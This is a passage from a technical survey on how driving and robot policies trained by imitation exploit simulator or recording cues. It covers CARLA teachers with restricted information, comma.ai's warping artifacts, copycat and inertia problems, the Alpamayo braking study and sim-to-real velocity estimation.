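| Narrow streets lined with parked cars | Slows |
| Rain, fog or darkness | Slows |
| Pedestrians | Stops once enough pixels of a moving pedestrian are visible |
| Other visible hazards nearby | Brakes even without a predicted collision |
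| Emergency vehicles | Stops fully once the camera or radar evidence is strong enough, then waits until the hazard has cleared |
| Turns across traffic that has right of way | Doubles the length, width and height of other vehicles when checking for collisions |

The rule for junctions needs a measure of how much of the view is blocked. The teacher computes a score for each camera,

$$s = \frac{q}{d_{\max}} \cdot \frac{|P_{\mathrm{vis}}|}{|P|}$$

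where $P$ is the set of valid points in the camera's view, $P_{\mathrm{vis}}$ is the subset that passes a filter on height, distance and type of object, $q$ is a high quantile of the distances to those points, and $d_{\max}$ scales the distance. The score lies between 0 and 1 and falls as nearby objects block more of the view.

This is close to the behaviour needed at the blind corner, because the student can copy such slowing from the image alone. But the slowdown is mild. All the speed reductions together take off at most 1.75 metres per second, which would slow a car in a 30 km/h zone from 30 to 23.7 km/h. With the same brakes, this shortens the braking distance by about 38 per cent, which would prevent some crashes at a blind corner and only make others less severe.

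The pedestrian rule also clarifies the earlier result. Zimmerlin and colleagues made the teacher brake later, while Nguyen and colleagues describe theirs as braking early, but both changes move braking closer to the moment when the pedestrian becomes visible. The first delays braking that came before that moment. The second brings forward braking that came after it, since PDM-Lite's reliance on predicted collisions could also make it stop late. On their project page, Nguyen and colleagues show a student trained on the unrestricted teacher hitting a pedestrian in clear conditions because it braked too late. They also point out a possible benefit of giving the teacher less information. The teacher now sometimes takes an unsafe gap, as a student might, and has to recover, so the recordings include recoveries for the student to copy.

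### The same student with a different teacher

To measure the effect of the restrictions, Nguyen and colleagues trained the same student network on either PDM-Lite's drives or the restricted teacher's, with the same amount of data from the same places. The network was TransFuser++, an improved TransFuser that they call TFv5. Training on the restricted teacher's drives raised the student's driving score from 22.51 to 34.05 on Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about two kilometres each, and from 83.56 to 84.94 on Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres each.

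The *driving score* for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes a route scores 36 if it hits two vehicles and 21.6 if it hits three, so the improvement on the longer routes was about as large as avoiding one vehicle collision per route. Because the penalties multiply, a student that makes slightly fewer mistakes per kilometre gains far more on a long route than on a short one, where it often makes none. That probably explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks.

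Each score is an average over three copies of the student, trained from different random starting values and tested once each. The reported spread on Longest6 v2 was 4.42 points with the old teacher and 1.50 with the new one. If these figures are standard deviations, the gain on Longest6 v2 and the smaller gain on Bench2Drive are each roughly four times their standard error. Three copies give only a rough estimate of the spread, but chance is unlikely to explain improvements on both benchmarks.

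After the restrictions, the teacher's driving score stayed at 73 on Longest6 v2 and fell slightly on Bench2Drive, from 97.0 to 96.8, so a better-scoring teacher can't explain the students' gains. But the teacher did drive differently. On Longest6 v2, it completed 93 per cent of the routes on average, down from 100, so it must have incurred lighter penalties to keep the same score. On Bench2Drive, the share of routes it finished without an infraction rose from 92.3 to 96.6 per cent.

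Nguyen and colleagues tested the visibility and uncertainty changes together, so we can't tell how much of the 11.5-point gain came from ignoring hidden road users and how much came from keeping wider margins around visible ones. Some of the gain may also come from slower driving. In the supplement, they note that low speeds make it much easier to react to other road users. They also report a measure of speed relative to surrounding traffic for the final LEAD student, which drove more slowly than three of the four rival models listed. A teacher that slowed by the same amount at random places would have been a useful comparison.

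### Steering towards the simulator's route markers

The remaining mismatch, intent, led to a different kind of dependency, on a signal that is available in deployment but may be less precise there. CARLA tells a student where to go through *target points*, map positions along the route. In the tests by Jaeger and colleagues, these were 30 metres apart on average and lay exactly in the centre of the lane. A real car's navigation system can also supply points along a route, but they may be less accurate.

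Jaeger and colleagues investigated why the leading CARLA models completed most of their routes, when students trained only on recordings should drift as their steering errors compound. They trained two versions of TransFuser. One received target points, and the other received commands such as "turn right at the next intersection", which give no information about where the lane is. The version with target points completed 84 per cent of its routes on average and never strayed more than 30 metres from them. The version with commands completed 56 per cent and strayed that far 0.86 times per kilometre. Training the second version on shifted and rotated camera images, a common way to teach recovery, didn't help it finish more of its routes. A much simpler network showed a similar difference, completing 86 per cent with target points and 50 per cent with commands.

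They then forced cars out of their lanes to see how they recovered. Models with target points planned a path towards the nearest one, which brought them back to the middle of the lane. In another trial they steered the cars onto the pavement, where the model with plain commands got stuck. The teacher's recorded path always passes through the target points, so heading for the next one is a shortcut that works throughout training. The shortcut also works in deployment, as long as the point is close.

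When the next target point was far away, beyond a bend, the same habit made the car cut the corner. Jaeger and colleagues show this for both TransFuser and another leading model, TCP, at night in a town that the models hadn't trained on. Both planned paths that crossed into the oncoming lane. TransFuser produces a map of the road as a by-product, and that map was fairly accurate at the time. The network had detected the bend, but its steering followed the target point.

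Jaeger and colleagues traced part of the problem to a step in TransFuser that averages its picture of the whole scene and so loses information about where things are. Replacing this step with one that preserves locations raised route completion from 84 to 93 per cent and cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated images reduced these collisions to 0.10. But the improved model still relied heavily on target points, and the team warned that real maps and positioning may not be accurate enough to support this kind of recovery.

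### What happened when LEAD weakened the shortcut

Nguyen and colleagues found that the bias remained after those improvements. If the target point was far away or in an odd place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the student failed to plan a coherent path. If the point was in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the student steered hard towards it and ignored traffic and obstacles. These failures occurred in clear weather and light traffic, so neither the sensors nor the teacher could have caused them.

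They suspected two causes. First, the target point entered the network late, through a small component with little capacity to combine it with the rest of the scene. They removed this component and fed the target point in alongside the scene information. Second, one point gives too little information about the route, especially before a lane change, so they gave the student the previous, current and next points. They also made the switch from the current point to the next happen closer to the current point, at 3 metres in training and 5 metres in testing instead of 7.5 metres, because at the old distance the next point was usually too far away to be informative.

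| Student and teacher | Longest6 v2 driving score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Old student, PDM-Lite | 22.51 ± 4.42 | 83.56 ± 0.32 |
| Old student, restricted teacher | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
| Late component removed | 40.70 ± 2.86 | 87.26 ± 0.47 |
| Three target points | 42.13 ± 0.75 | 89.29 ± 0.45 |

The last step raised the Longest6 v2 score from 40.70 to 42.13, but this gain is smaller than the spread of the 40.70 result, so it is weak evidence on its own. The gain of about two points on Bench2Drive is clearer.

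Infractions generally fell with each change, but route deviations rose. Steering straight for the nearest target point was a shortcut that had also brought the student back on course after mistakes, and without it the student had no learned way to recover. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using DAgger or reinforcement learning to teach recovery.

### How far the results reach

The final student, TFv6, had more data, a larger network and added radar. It scored 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95.2 on Bench2Drive, compared with 73 and 96.8 for the restricted teacher. Their Bench2Drive scores were close, but the student finished only 86.8 per cent of routes without an infraction, ten percentage points fewer than the teacher. TFv6 scored 40 per cent on tests of giving way, the same as the older student. One possible reason is that the best version of TFv6 has no rear camera, and restricting the teacher can't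 make up for a missing sensor. Zimmerlin and colleagues' student also lacked a rear camera and couldn't identify emergency vehicles approaching from behind.

The towns in both benchmarks also appeared in training. On 20 routes of about 12 kilometres in a town withheld from training, TFv6 had a driving score of 3.52, compared with 1.08 for its predecessor and 36.30 for PDM-Lite. Scores on such long routes are hard to interpret, because each infraction multiplies the penalty and a car can score higher by stopping early. Zimmerlin and colleagues raised their student's score on these routes from 1.08 to 3.73 by stopping it after about a kilometre. Nguyen and colleagues didn't do this.

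*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving models on unfamiliar hazards. It uses pairs of CARLA routes with the same road and traffic, in which one route has a familiar hazard and the other a changed version, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. On average, seven learned models succeeded 22.8 per cent less often on the changed routes. One of the largest drops, 31.8 per cent, came from a model that received the true positions of objects, so accurate information about hazards didn't prevent it from learning narrow habits. In their code repository, Nguyen and colleagues report that TFv6 succeeded on 93.3 per cent of the familiar routes and 70.7 per cent of the changed ones. Both figures are the best in their comparison, but the relative drop, 24.2 per cent, is slightly larger than the older student's 22.2 per cent. A better-matched teacher and better route information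 seem to have raised success rates overall without reducing the relative drop on unfamiliar hazards.

All these tests ran in CARLA, and Gerstenecker and colleagues say they don't claim their results carry over to real roads. LEAD also includes tests on real recordings. Adding its simulated data to the training of a camera-only version of the student raised the score from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIM v1 and from 28.3 to 31.4 on NAVSIM v2, two benchmarks built from real drives. On a Waymo benchmark of rare and dangerous situations, the score rose from 7.51 to 7.76 out of 10. NAVSIM v1 and the Waymo benchmark are open-loop tests, which judge a planned path of a few seconds. NAVSIM v2 approximates a closed loop by also scoring the model from nearby starting positions, using images rendered in advance.

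In the real-data tests, Nguyen and colleagues used the simulator's labels of what was in each image but left out the teacher's driving, because its style differs from that of human drivers. The gains therefore show that simulated images help a network learn to recognise what is in an image. They provide no evidence that restricting a teacher's information makes a real car safer, and the paper leaves closed-loop tests in the real world to future work.

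As of December 2026, LEAD appears to have no published test on a real vehicle. In related work, *OPTED* (2026), which cites LEAD, fine-tunes a student on its own driving, with a teacher that works without rendered images. *DriveZero* (2026) trains a camera-only student on recorded real images, guided by a teacher that learned through reinforcement learning from the true positions of objects. The student outscored the human driver on NAVSIM v1, but its closed-loop test was in a simulator.

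Physical tests exist for smaller and slower machines. *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) describes a camera-based policy that was trained in simulation and then, without further training, drove a small personal vehicle along a laboratory corridor at up to 0.3 metres per second. It avoided collisions in every real trial, though its path varied more from side to side than in simulation. The experiment didn't compare teachers with different amounts of information. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a miniature car for re-testing designs evaluated mainly in simulation, which could make such a comparison affordable. For full-size cars, *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes direct closed-loop use of simulator-trained driving models as still very limited, partly because most such policies take inputs that only a simulator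 can supply, such as an exact overhead map of the surroundings.

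## How do driving models pick up clues left by the simulator or the human driver?

The CARLA students learned from teachers that could read the simulator's records. A model that learns from recordings of human drivers has no such teacher, but the recordings can still contain clues that disappear once the model is driving. The company comma.ai has described several cases from its own product, a small device that people fit to an ordinary car. The device runs openpilot, software that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises.

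### Why plain imitation drifts out of the lane

The simplest way to train a driving model is to show it video of people driving and have it predict the path they took. comma.ai found that a model trained this way predicted the human path fairly well but didn't stay on course when it drove. On a long, straight road, a human driver will most likely carry straight on, whether the car is in the centre of the lane or ten centimetres off. The model learns to do the same, so it doesn't steer back to the centre after a gust of wind or a small steering error.

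To teach recovery, comma.ai needed video from a car that had strayed, along with the right way back. It made this from ordinary recordings:

1. The model proposes a path from the current image.
2. A controller turns the path into steering, and a simple physics model computes where the car would go.
3. The simulator warps the next recorded frame to look as if the camera had moved there, treating everything in view as part of a flat road.
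4. Random disturbances push the car off course, and the model trains to predict the path that the human drove, as seen from the new position.

### How the warp gave the answer away

The model learned to steer back to the human's path in the simulator by using the warping in the simulator's images as a cue. On the road, where the images had no such warping, it never recovered from its mistakes.

The simulator distorts the image by an amount $w(y)$, where $y$ is the car's sideways distance from the human's path. The image needs no distortion when the car is on that path, so $w(0)=0$. A model that can recognise the size and direction of the distortion can work out $y$ and steer back by that distance, without learning anything about lanes. This is also easier to learn, because the distortion always follows the same rule, while lane markings and parked cars differ from road to road. A real camera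 image has no such distortion, so on the road the model always estimated $y=0$ and steered as if the car were already on the ideal path.

The privileged information here was the human driver's path. It reached the model through the camera image, so this is an encoded dependency, like the one in NVIDIA's steering network.

### Limiting what the vision network can pass on

comma.ai thought it would be extremely hard to build a simulator without obvious artifacts, so it tried to make the model blind to them. It first trained a vision network on unwarped video to turn each scene into a *feature vector*, a list of numbers from which a second network could predict the human's path. It then froze the vision network and trained a new driving policy in the simulator, using only the feature vector as input.

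In unwarped video, the warp is always zero, so detecting it can't improve the prediction. In tests, however, comma.ai found that the feature vector contained information about the warp. The company therefore added a penalty on the amount of information in the vector, measured by KL divergence. The penalty must be strong enough to remove traces of the warp without removing useful details of the road. With a suitable weight, the new policy worked in simulation and on the road.

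A later version limited the vector to about 700 bits. The limit follows from a standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. If a vector has $n$ numbers and each has independent random noise added to it, the vector can carry at most

$$C = \frac{n}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

bits, where $S/N$ is the ratio of signal power to noise power. For example, 500 numbers with six times as much signal as noise can carry about 700 bits. By comparison, two uncompressed colour images of 128 by 256 pixels take up about 1.6 million.

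A limit of 700 bits isn't enough by itself to exclude the warp, because ten bits can encode a shift of up to four metres either way to the nearest centimetre. The limit works because the vision network learned what to encode by training on video in which the warp was useless, and useful details of the road took up the limited space. Training the vision network in the simulator under the same limit would have rewarded it for using ten bits to encode the warp.

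Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of comma.ai's driving model in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*. One learned by imitation alone. Another trained in an improved version of the warping simulator, which estimates the depth of each point in the image instead of assuming a flat road. The third trained in a *world model*, a neural network that generates video of what would happen next. The imitation-only model passed 5 of 24 tests of returning to the lane centre, while the other two passed all 24. But the imitation-only model also had the lowest open-loop error, at 0.361 compared with 0.369 and 0.394 for the other two, so a team choosing by that measure would have picked the model that did worst on the lane-centre tests.

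This comparison measures the benefit of simulator training, not the benefit of the information limit. The evidence that the limit helps is comma.ai's report that its earlier simulator-trained model failed on the road and the later one didn't.

According to Goff and colleagues, comma.ai shipped steering trained in the warping simulator with openpilot 0.8.15 and speed control with version 0.9.0. The company now reports more than 30,000 cars with its devices and over 414 million miles driven. It would be hard to reach those totals with a model that never corrected its position. But they don't measure safety, because they cover many versions of the software and a human driver was there to correct its mistakes.

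### A car that changed speed without tilting

In September 2026, comma.ai described another simulator artifact, which affected speed. When the company introduced a mode that let the network control speed as well as steering, the network tended to keep its starting speed. It might drive at 55 miles an hour indefinitely on a long, empty highway.

Engineers at comma.ai noticed that the network learned to brake and accelerate only if they added a lot of random pitch (nose-up and nose-down movement) to the simulation. They traced this to the simulated car, which could change speed without tilting, whereas a real car tilts slightly whenever it brakes or accelerates. They concluded that the network could use this difference as a clue. For instance, a speed change without a tilt could reveal that the simulator, not the human driver, had caused it.

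None of nine test runs settled at a good highway speed before the engineers linked pitch to acceleration, and two of six did afterwards. comma.ai calls this much better, but there were few runs. If the fix had no effect, the two successes would both fall among the last six of the 15 runs about one time in seven by chance.

The missing tilt was probably only part of the problem, because the release notes for *openpilot 0.11* give another reason for the poor speed control. The old simulator could reproduce only small departures from the human's speed, so the model saw few examples of speeding up or slowing down to a suitable speed.

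### Replacing the simulator with a learned one

comma.ai has since stopped warping video to train its driving policy. With *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, a world model took over from hand-written planning software as the source of the correct actions during training, but the images still came from the old simulator. Since version 0.11, released in March 2026, the world model has generated the images too. The company says that the information limit had held back improvements, because each improvement to the policy brought a new risk of cheating.

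The paper also argues that a policy won't cheat as long as it is smaller than the simulator, which has two billion parameters. This seems too strong. A small network can't learn everything about a large simulator, but it needs only one simple clue to cheat. The warp was such a clue, and a large network could leave an equally simple one in the images it generates. More data and computing power can make the images more realistic on average, but a small, consistent flaw could remain.

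The world model also has privileged information. Goff and colleagues found that it couldn't recover from mistakes if it had only past images, so they gave it images from later in the recording too. The generated scene then has to lead up to that future, for example by turning a traffic light green. The same network supplies the actions that the policy copies, so it might begin to slow for something that the policy can't yet see. This difference in information could create an imitation gap, though comma.ai hasn't reported any failure from it.

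The company says that, on the road, version 0.11 chooses highway speeds better and reacts better around parked cars. Drivers using the development version now choose the network's speed control over openpilot's conventional cruise control. This is encouraging evidence about comfort and usefulness, but people could prefer a system that still has rare, dangerous faults.

### When past speed reveals what the human saw

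Recordings of human driving can also produce the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. If the recorded car has begun to slow, the human has probably seen a reason to stop. A model can therefore learn to brake because the car is already slowing, without learning to recognise the reason.

Suppose a driver brakes for four seconds in a recording with five frames per second. In 19 of the 20 braking frames, the car was already braking in the previous frame. A model that repeats the previous action gets those 19 right and misses only the first. But when the model is driving, missing the first frame means it never starts braking.

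A car can always measure its speed, so the model still receives it at deployment, but that speed no longer reflects what a human driver saw. Unlike the car hidden at the blind corner, the reason for braking is often visible in the images, so the model could have learned the right rule from them.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), working at the driverless-car company Waymo, described this problem in *ChauffeurNet*. Their network learned from about 60 days of human driving, and its input was a drawing of the scene from above that included a trail of the car's past positions. They warned that such a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car has already begun to slow, and so never stop when the network itself is driving. To prevent this, they deleted the trail from half of the training examples, keeping only the car's current position.

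They also ran paired tests on their final model, simulating 20 scenarios with and without stop signs and 20 with and without other vehicles. The model behaved correctly in every one, which is good evidence that it responded to the signs and vehicles themselves. But all the models they compared had been trained with trail deletion, so the results don't show how much the deletion contributed.

Open-loop error was misleading here too. The basic model had a lower error than the final one on 10,000 recorded examples, but in 20 closed-loop simulation scenarios that started with the car out of position, it never recovered, while the final model always did. The final model had trained on artificially disturbed paths and with penalties for collisions and leaving the road. It also drove a real car.

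### Cars that stop and don't start again

A model that relies on past speed can also keep a car stationary when it should move. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) called this the *inertia problem*. A car waiting at a red light is almost always still stationary in the next frame, so a model trained on such frames can associate low speed with not accelerating, and then fail to move off when the light changes.

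The experiments used CARLA and recordings from a simulated expert, so the clue can arise without a human driver. The researchers counted the trips that failed because the car had not tried to move for at least the last eight seconds. The share of such failures grew with the amount of training data. In most conditions, the models did best with 10 hours of recordings, even though 100 were available. The extra hours mostly repeated common situations, which made the false association stronger.

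One partial remedy was to train the vision network to also predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages the network to detect visible reasons for a speed, such as a red light or free space ahead. In a new town and new weather, the change raised the success rate from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets, from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic and only from 54 to 56 per cent in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

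Two models that differed only in their random starting values also failed in different ways. One crashed more, often into the car in front, while the other stopped a lot even when there was no danger.

### Planning a path with the cameras blank

By 2023, many researchers were comparing driving models on nuScenes, a collection of recorded real drives. The usual test was open-loop and measured the distance between a model's planned path and the human's over the next three seconds. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a simple network that received only the car's own motion, such as its speed and past path, and no camera or laser data. It performed about as well as models that used camera or laser data, and its average distance error was about 20 per cent lower.

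In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the test without the past path, since a human had driven it. Their network used only *ego status* (the car's current speed, acceleration and rotation) and a command such as "turn left", and its average error was 0.35 metres. VAD, a leading model that uses cameras, had an average error of 0.37 metres with ego status and 1.25 metres without it. Li and colleagues found that the car was driving straight ahead in 73.9 per cent of the data, and in those cases keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough.

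They then altered VAD's inputs one at a time:

| Input to VAD | Average distance from the human's path | Planned paths that hit an obstacle | Planned paths that hit the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| All cameras blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed reading raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |

The results for altered speed are weaker evidence of a fault than they seem. A faster car travels farther in three seconds, so any planner's path should differ from the recorded one. The results with blank cameras are more troubling, because VAD's average error rose by only nine centimetres even though it could no longer detect any objects. However, the rate of kerb collisions, a measure that Li and colleagues introduced, rose by half, which suggests that the cameras did help to keep the car on the road.

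The team also examined their own camera-based model. With ego status as an input, it trained very quickly, but its internal map of the scene was most active close to the car and often behind it. Without ego status, the activity was concentrated on the road ahead. Ego status seems to have reduced the training error so fast that the images could do little to reduce it further.

These results depend on the recordings. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested several models on more varied and difficult traffic, and the planner without cameras had the highest open-loop error and drove worst in closed-loop tests. Harder recordings can therefore expose a model that ignores the road completely. They are less certain to expose one that uses its cameras to steer but mostly ignores them when deciding whether to brake.

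Developers are still dealing with the problem. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) names two key challenges in training driving models: the *copycat problem*, in which a model repeats its past motion, and the bias towards target points that Jaeger and colleagues found in CARLA. KE:SAI says its training method addresses both.

### Detecting an obstacle and driving into it

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether newer driving models brake for what they see. It focused on Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and then plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The paper also reports smaller tests on two other models, Senna and VaVAM.

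Paired tests in CARLA compared Alpamayo's planned paths with and without a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. At the first six locations, 58.1 per cent of the planned paths ran through the space occupied by the obstacle. At six new locations, 65.0 per cent did.

A model might correct a bad plan as it got closer, so the team also ran closed-loop tests in a simulator that reconstructs real recorded scenes. In one test, they placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. In another, a car that was already in the recording either drove on or stopped. They tested Senna separately because it chooses actions such as "decelerate" instead of planning a path.

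| Model and test | Without the hazard | With the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5, vehicle placed ahead, 24 scenes | Front collision in about 1 run in 4 | Front collision in about 4 runs in 5 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, car ahead stops, 24 scenes where braking was necessary | No contact with that car | Contact in 13 runs |
| Senna, decisions to slow down or stop | 12% | 12% |

In the test with the placed vehicle, Alpamayo failed to brake enough at points where a gentle stop, with a deceleration of 0.35 to 1.4 metres per second squared, was still possible. When the car ahead stopped, Alpamayo slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the run in which that car drove on, but this often wasn't enough. Senna often described the stopped vehicle in its written output, but it chose to brake no more often than on a clear road. How often it chose to brake did change when the researchers altered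 the speed they gave it as input.

Cercola and colleagues tried to separate several possible reasons why a model might hit an obstacle. They first checked whether Alpamayo had detected the obstacle. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal representation of the images whether the obstacle was there, with a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This shows that the model represented the obstacle, but it doesn't prove that the model used the information. The matched scenes also made the classifier's task easier than it would be in ordinary traffic.

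The researchers then checked whether the model could produce a safe stop. Alpamayo creates a path by refining random noise in small steps, and at each step they nudged the path towards stopping short of the obstacle, without retraining the model. With the obstacle's exact position supplied, the share of planned paths that ran into it fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent at the first locations and from 65.0 to 6.0 per cent at the new ones. In the 24 scenes where the car ahead stopped and braking was necessary, collisions fell from 13 to zero. The remaining failures at the first locations all involved obstacles eight metres away, where there wasn't always room to stop, so some of the original 58.1 per cent was unavoidable.

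If the model could detect the obstacle and plan a stop, the obstacle probably had too little influence on the plan. The team removed one input at a time in 120 recorded scenes. Removing the history of the car's motion changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In another 120 scenes, chosen for unusual events such as roadworks and dense crowds, the ratio was about 12. The cameras had much more influence on steering.

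The model's written reasoning had even less effect on its speed. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle eight metres ahead so that it sat across the lane instead of along it, the share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the words, but it suggests that the written explanation is a poor guide to what the car will do.

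All this is consistent with a model that has learned to continue the speed in its recordings. However, Cercola and colleagues didn't retrain Alpamayo without the motion history, so they haven't shown that this clue caused the failure. Removing it might not be enough to prevent collisions, because VaVAM, which has no direct speed input, collided in the same scenes and at the same rate as Alpamayo in the closed-loop comparison. VaVAM also left the road in most runs.

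The repair that eliminated the collisions used privileged information, namely the obstacle's exact position from the simulator. When the researchers instead estimated the position from Alpamayo's own image representation, the share of paths that ran into the obstacle at the new CARLA locations fell from 65.0 to 11.7 per cent. But the estimates didn't carry over to the simulator built from real recordings. Even after the researchers refitted them there, the estimates distinguished a vehicle from an empty road better than a stopped vehicle from a moving one, so a car that relied on them might brake for normal traffic.

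### Why recorded drives hide the failure

Cercola and colleagues give two reasons why tests on recorded drives can miss this fault. First, human drivers usually slow down early, so recordings contain very few moments when a car is still moving fast toward a stationary obstacle in its path. Under a strict definition, the team found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes. Second, a model could fail in all of these frames and still have an excellent average score.

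Recordings also don't include the same moment without the obstacle. When a human driver brakes behind a stopped car, the driver's speed, distance from the stopped car and response all change together. A model that brakes in that recording may be responding to the stopped car or to the human's earlier braking, and the recording alone isn't enough to tell which.

The team's own recorded scenes illustrate the difficulty. They found 273 moments in which a stationary object was 8 to 45 metres ahead, roughly in the car's path. The distance that Alpamayo planned to travel had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and only 0.009 with the distance to the object. This pattern could come from a model that ignores obstacles, but a careful human's path might have shown much the same one, because most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb and none required the car to brake. Only 2.5 per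 cent of the planned paths ran into the object. Only the paired scenes showed that the model would fail when braking was necessary.

All the hazards in the study were simulated, so we can't use the collision rates to estimate how often a real car would crash. Cercola and colleagues present them as a measure of how strongly an obstacle affects the model's plan, and they leave tests with real vehicles to future work.

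## Which simulator signals do robots lose on real hardware?

Physics software calculates the position and speed of every part of a simulated robot in order to move it, so a training program can pass those numbers straight to the policy. On a real robot, each number has to come from a sensor or an estimate. NVIDIA lists ground friction, exact object poses (positions and orientations) and labels for the things in a scene among the data that simulators supply easily and real robots don't.

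These signals are easier to find than the traces of warping in comma.ai's images, because they appear by name in the policy's list of inputs. But engineers often replace the exact number with an estimate in the same format, and a policy trained on exact numbers hasn't learned how much to rely on an estimate.

| Exact signal in simulation | What a real robot has instead | Safe behaviour that can depend on it |
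|---|---|---|
| Body velocity | An estimate from acceleration and leg movement | Recovering balance, stopping in time |
| Foot contact | Foot sensors, or an estimate from joint readings | Putting weight only on a foot that is down |
| Friction | Little evidence until something slips | Taking cautious steps, holding an object firmly |
| Terrain height | A camera or laser map, or an estimate from the legs | Lifting feet over steps, avoiding holes |
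| Object pose | An estimate from camera images | Fitting parts together without forcing them |
| Distance to obstacles | Whatever is in the sensors' view | Avoiding collisions |

### Body velocity

Most walking robots carry an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and how fast the body is turning. It can't measure steady forward speed, because standing still and gliding at one metre per second produce the same reading. Software can estimate velocity by adding up the accelerations, but this also adds up their errors. A constant error $b$ in the acceleration becomes a velocity error of $bt$ after $t$ seconds. The sensor also responds to gravity, which the software must subtract using its estimate of the robot's tilt. If that estimate is wrong by one degree, about 0.17 metres per second squared of gravity remains, and the velocity is wrong by about half a metre per second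 after three seconds. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that velocity estimates made from acceleration often diverge in this way.

The legs can supply a correction. If a foot is still on the ground, the body must be moving in the opposite direction to the foot's movement relative to the body. With $p$ as the foot's position relative to the body, $\dot p$ as its rate of change and $\omega$ as the body's rate of turning, the estimated velocity is

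$$\hat v = -(\dot p + \omega \times p)$$

In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (2021), the robot applied this correction whenever a contact sensor showed that a foot was down. The researchers found the resulting velocity reasonable, although the robot's estimated position drifted.

The correction fails when the foot slips. If the foot slides over the ground at velocity $u$, the formula gives the true velocity minus $u$. For example, if a robot braking on ice is moving at 1 metre per second and its feet skid forward at 0.4, the estimate is 0.6. Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, observed that existing estimators become unreliable on ice and sand.

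An error of this size matters for balance. In a standard simplified model, a robot whose body is at height $h$ and moving at speed $v$ can come to rest by putting a foot $v\sqrt{h/g}$ ahead of it, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a body 30 centimetres high moving at 1 metre per second, that distance is about 17 centimetres. A robot that estimates its speed at 0.6 metres per second would step about 7 centimetres short. A trained policy has to solve the same problem, although it doesn't calculate this formula, and training with exact velocity doesn't reward it for leaving a margin for error.

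According to *Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, a guide for NVIDIA's robot simulation software Isaac Lab, a policy that relied on the body's linear velocity in training can't go onto a real robot until developers remove that input. In the guide's example, which uses the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, a teacher policy trains with the velocity. A student policy then learns to copy the teacher using only signals that the inertial measurement unit (IMU), the joint sensors and the controller can supply. Finally, the student trains by reinforcement learning with those same inputs, which lets it improve on the averaged actions that copying alone would produce.

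The guide also assumes that developers first try the policy in a second simulator. NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* recommends this to check that a policy hasn't adapted to the peculiarities of one physics engine. But the second simulator can also supply exact velocity, so a policy could pass while depending on it completely. In its example, NVIDIA avoided this problem by training a policy for the four-legged ANYmal robot using only observations that the robot's real sensors could supply. The physical robot then walked using that policy at ETH Zurich.

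Leaving velocity out of a policy's inputs can make walking harder to learn, so some designs add other information. *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot* (2026) gives the policy its last three actions because the robot's small body and limited sensors make velocity hard to estimate.

Ji and colleagues instead trained an estimator and a policy together. The estimator learned to predict velocity, foot height and the probability of foot contact from sensor readings, using the simulator's true values as targets. The policy received these predictions, never the true values. When slipping feet made the predictions poor in training, the policy could learn to move more cautiously. A real Mini Cheetah robot using the system ran at 3.54 metres per second over a plate with a friction coefficient of 0.22, compared with a top speed of 3.75 on normal flat ground. The lowest coefficient in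 the training range was 0.4.

### Safety rules that assume the state is exact

Some robots have a *safety filter*, a program that checks each planned action and overrides it if it would break a rule. A simple rule for avoiding collisions is that the distance $d$ to an obstacle must be at least the stopping distance:

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed and $a$ is its braking deceleration. The rule prevents every collision with a stationary obstacle if all three numbers are right.

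A robot moving at 1 metre per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 50 centimetres to stop. If it estimates its speed as 0.6 metres per second, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 18 centimetres and intervenes only when the obstacle is that close, so the robot hits it at 0.8 metres per second. Testing the filter in simulation with exact speed would never reveal this.

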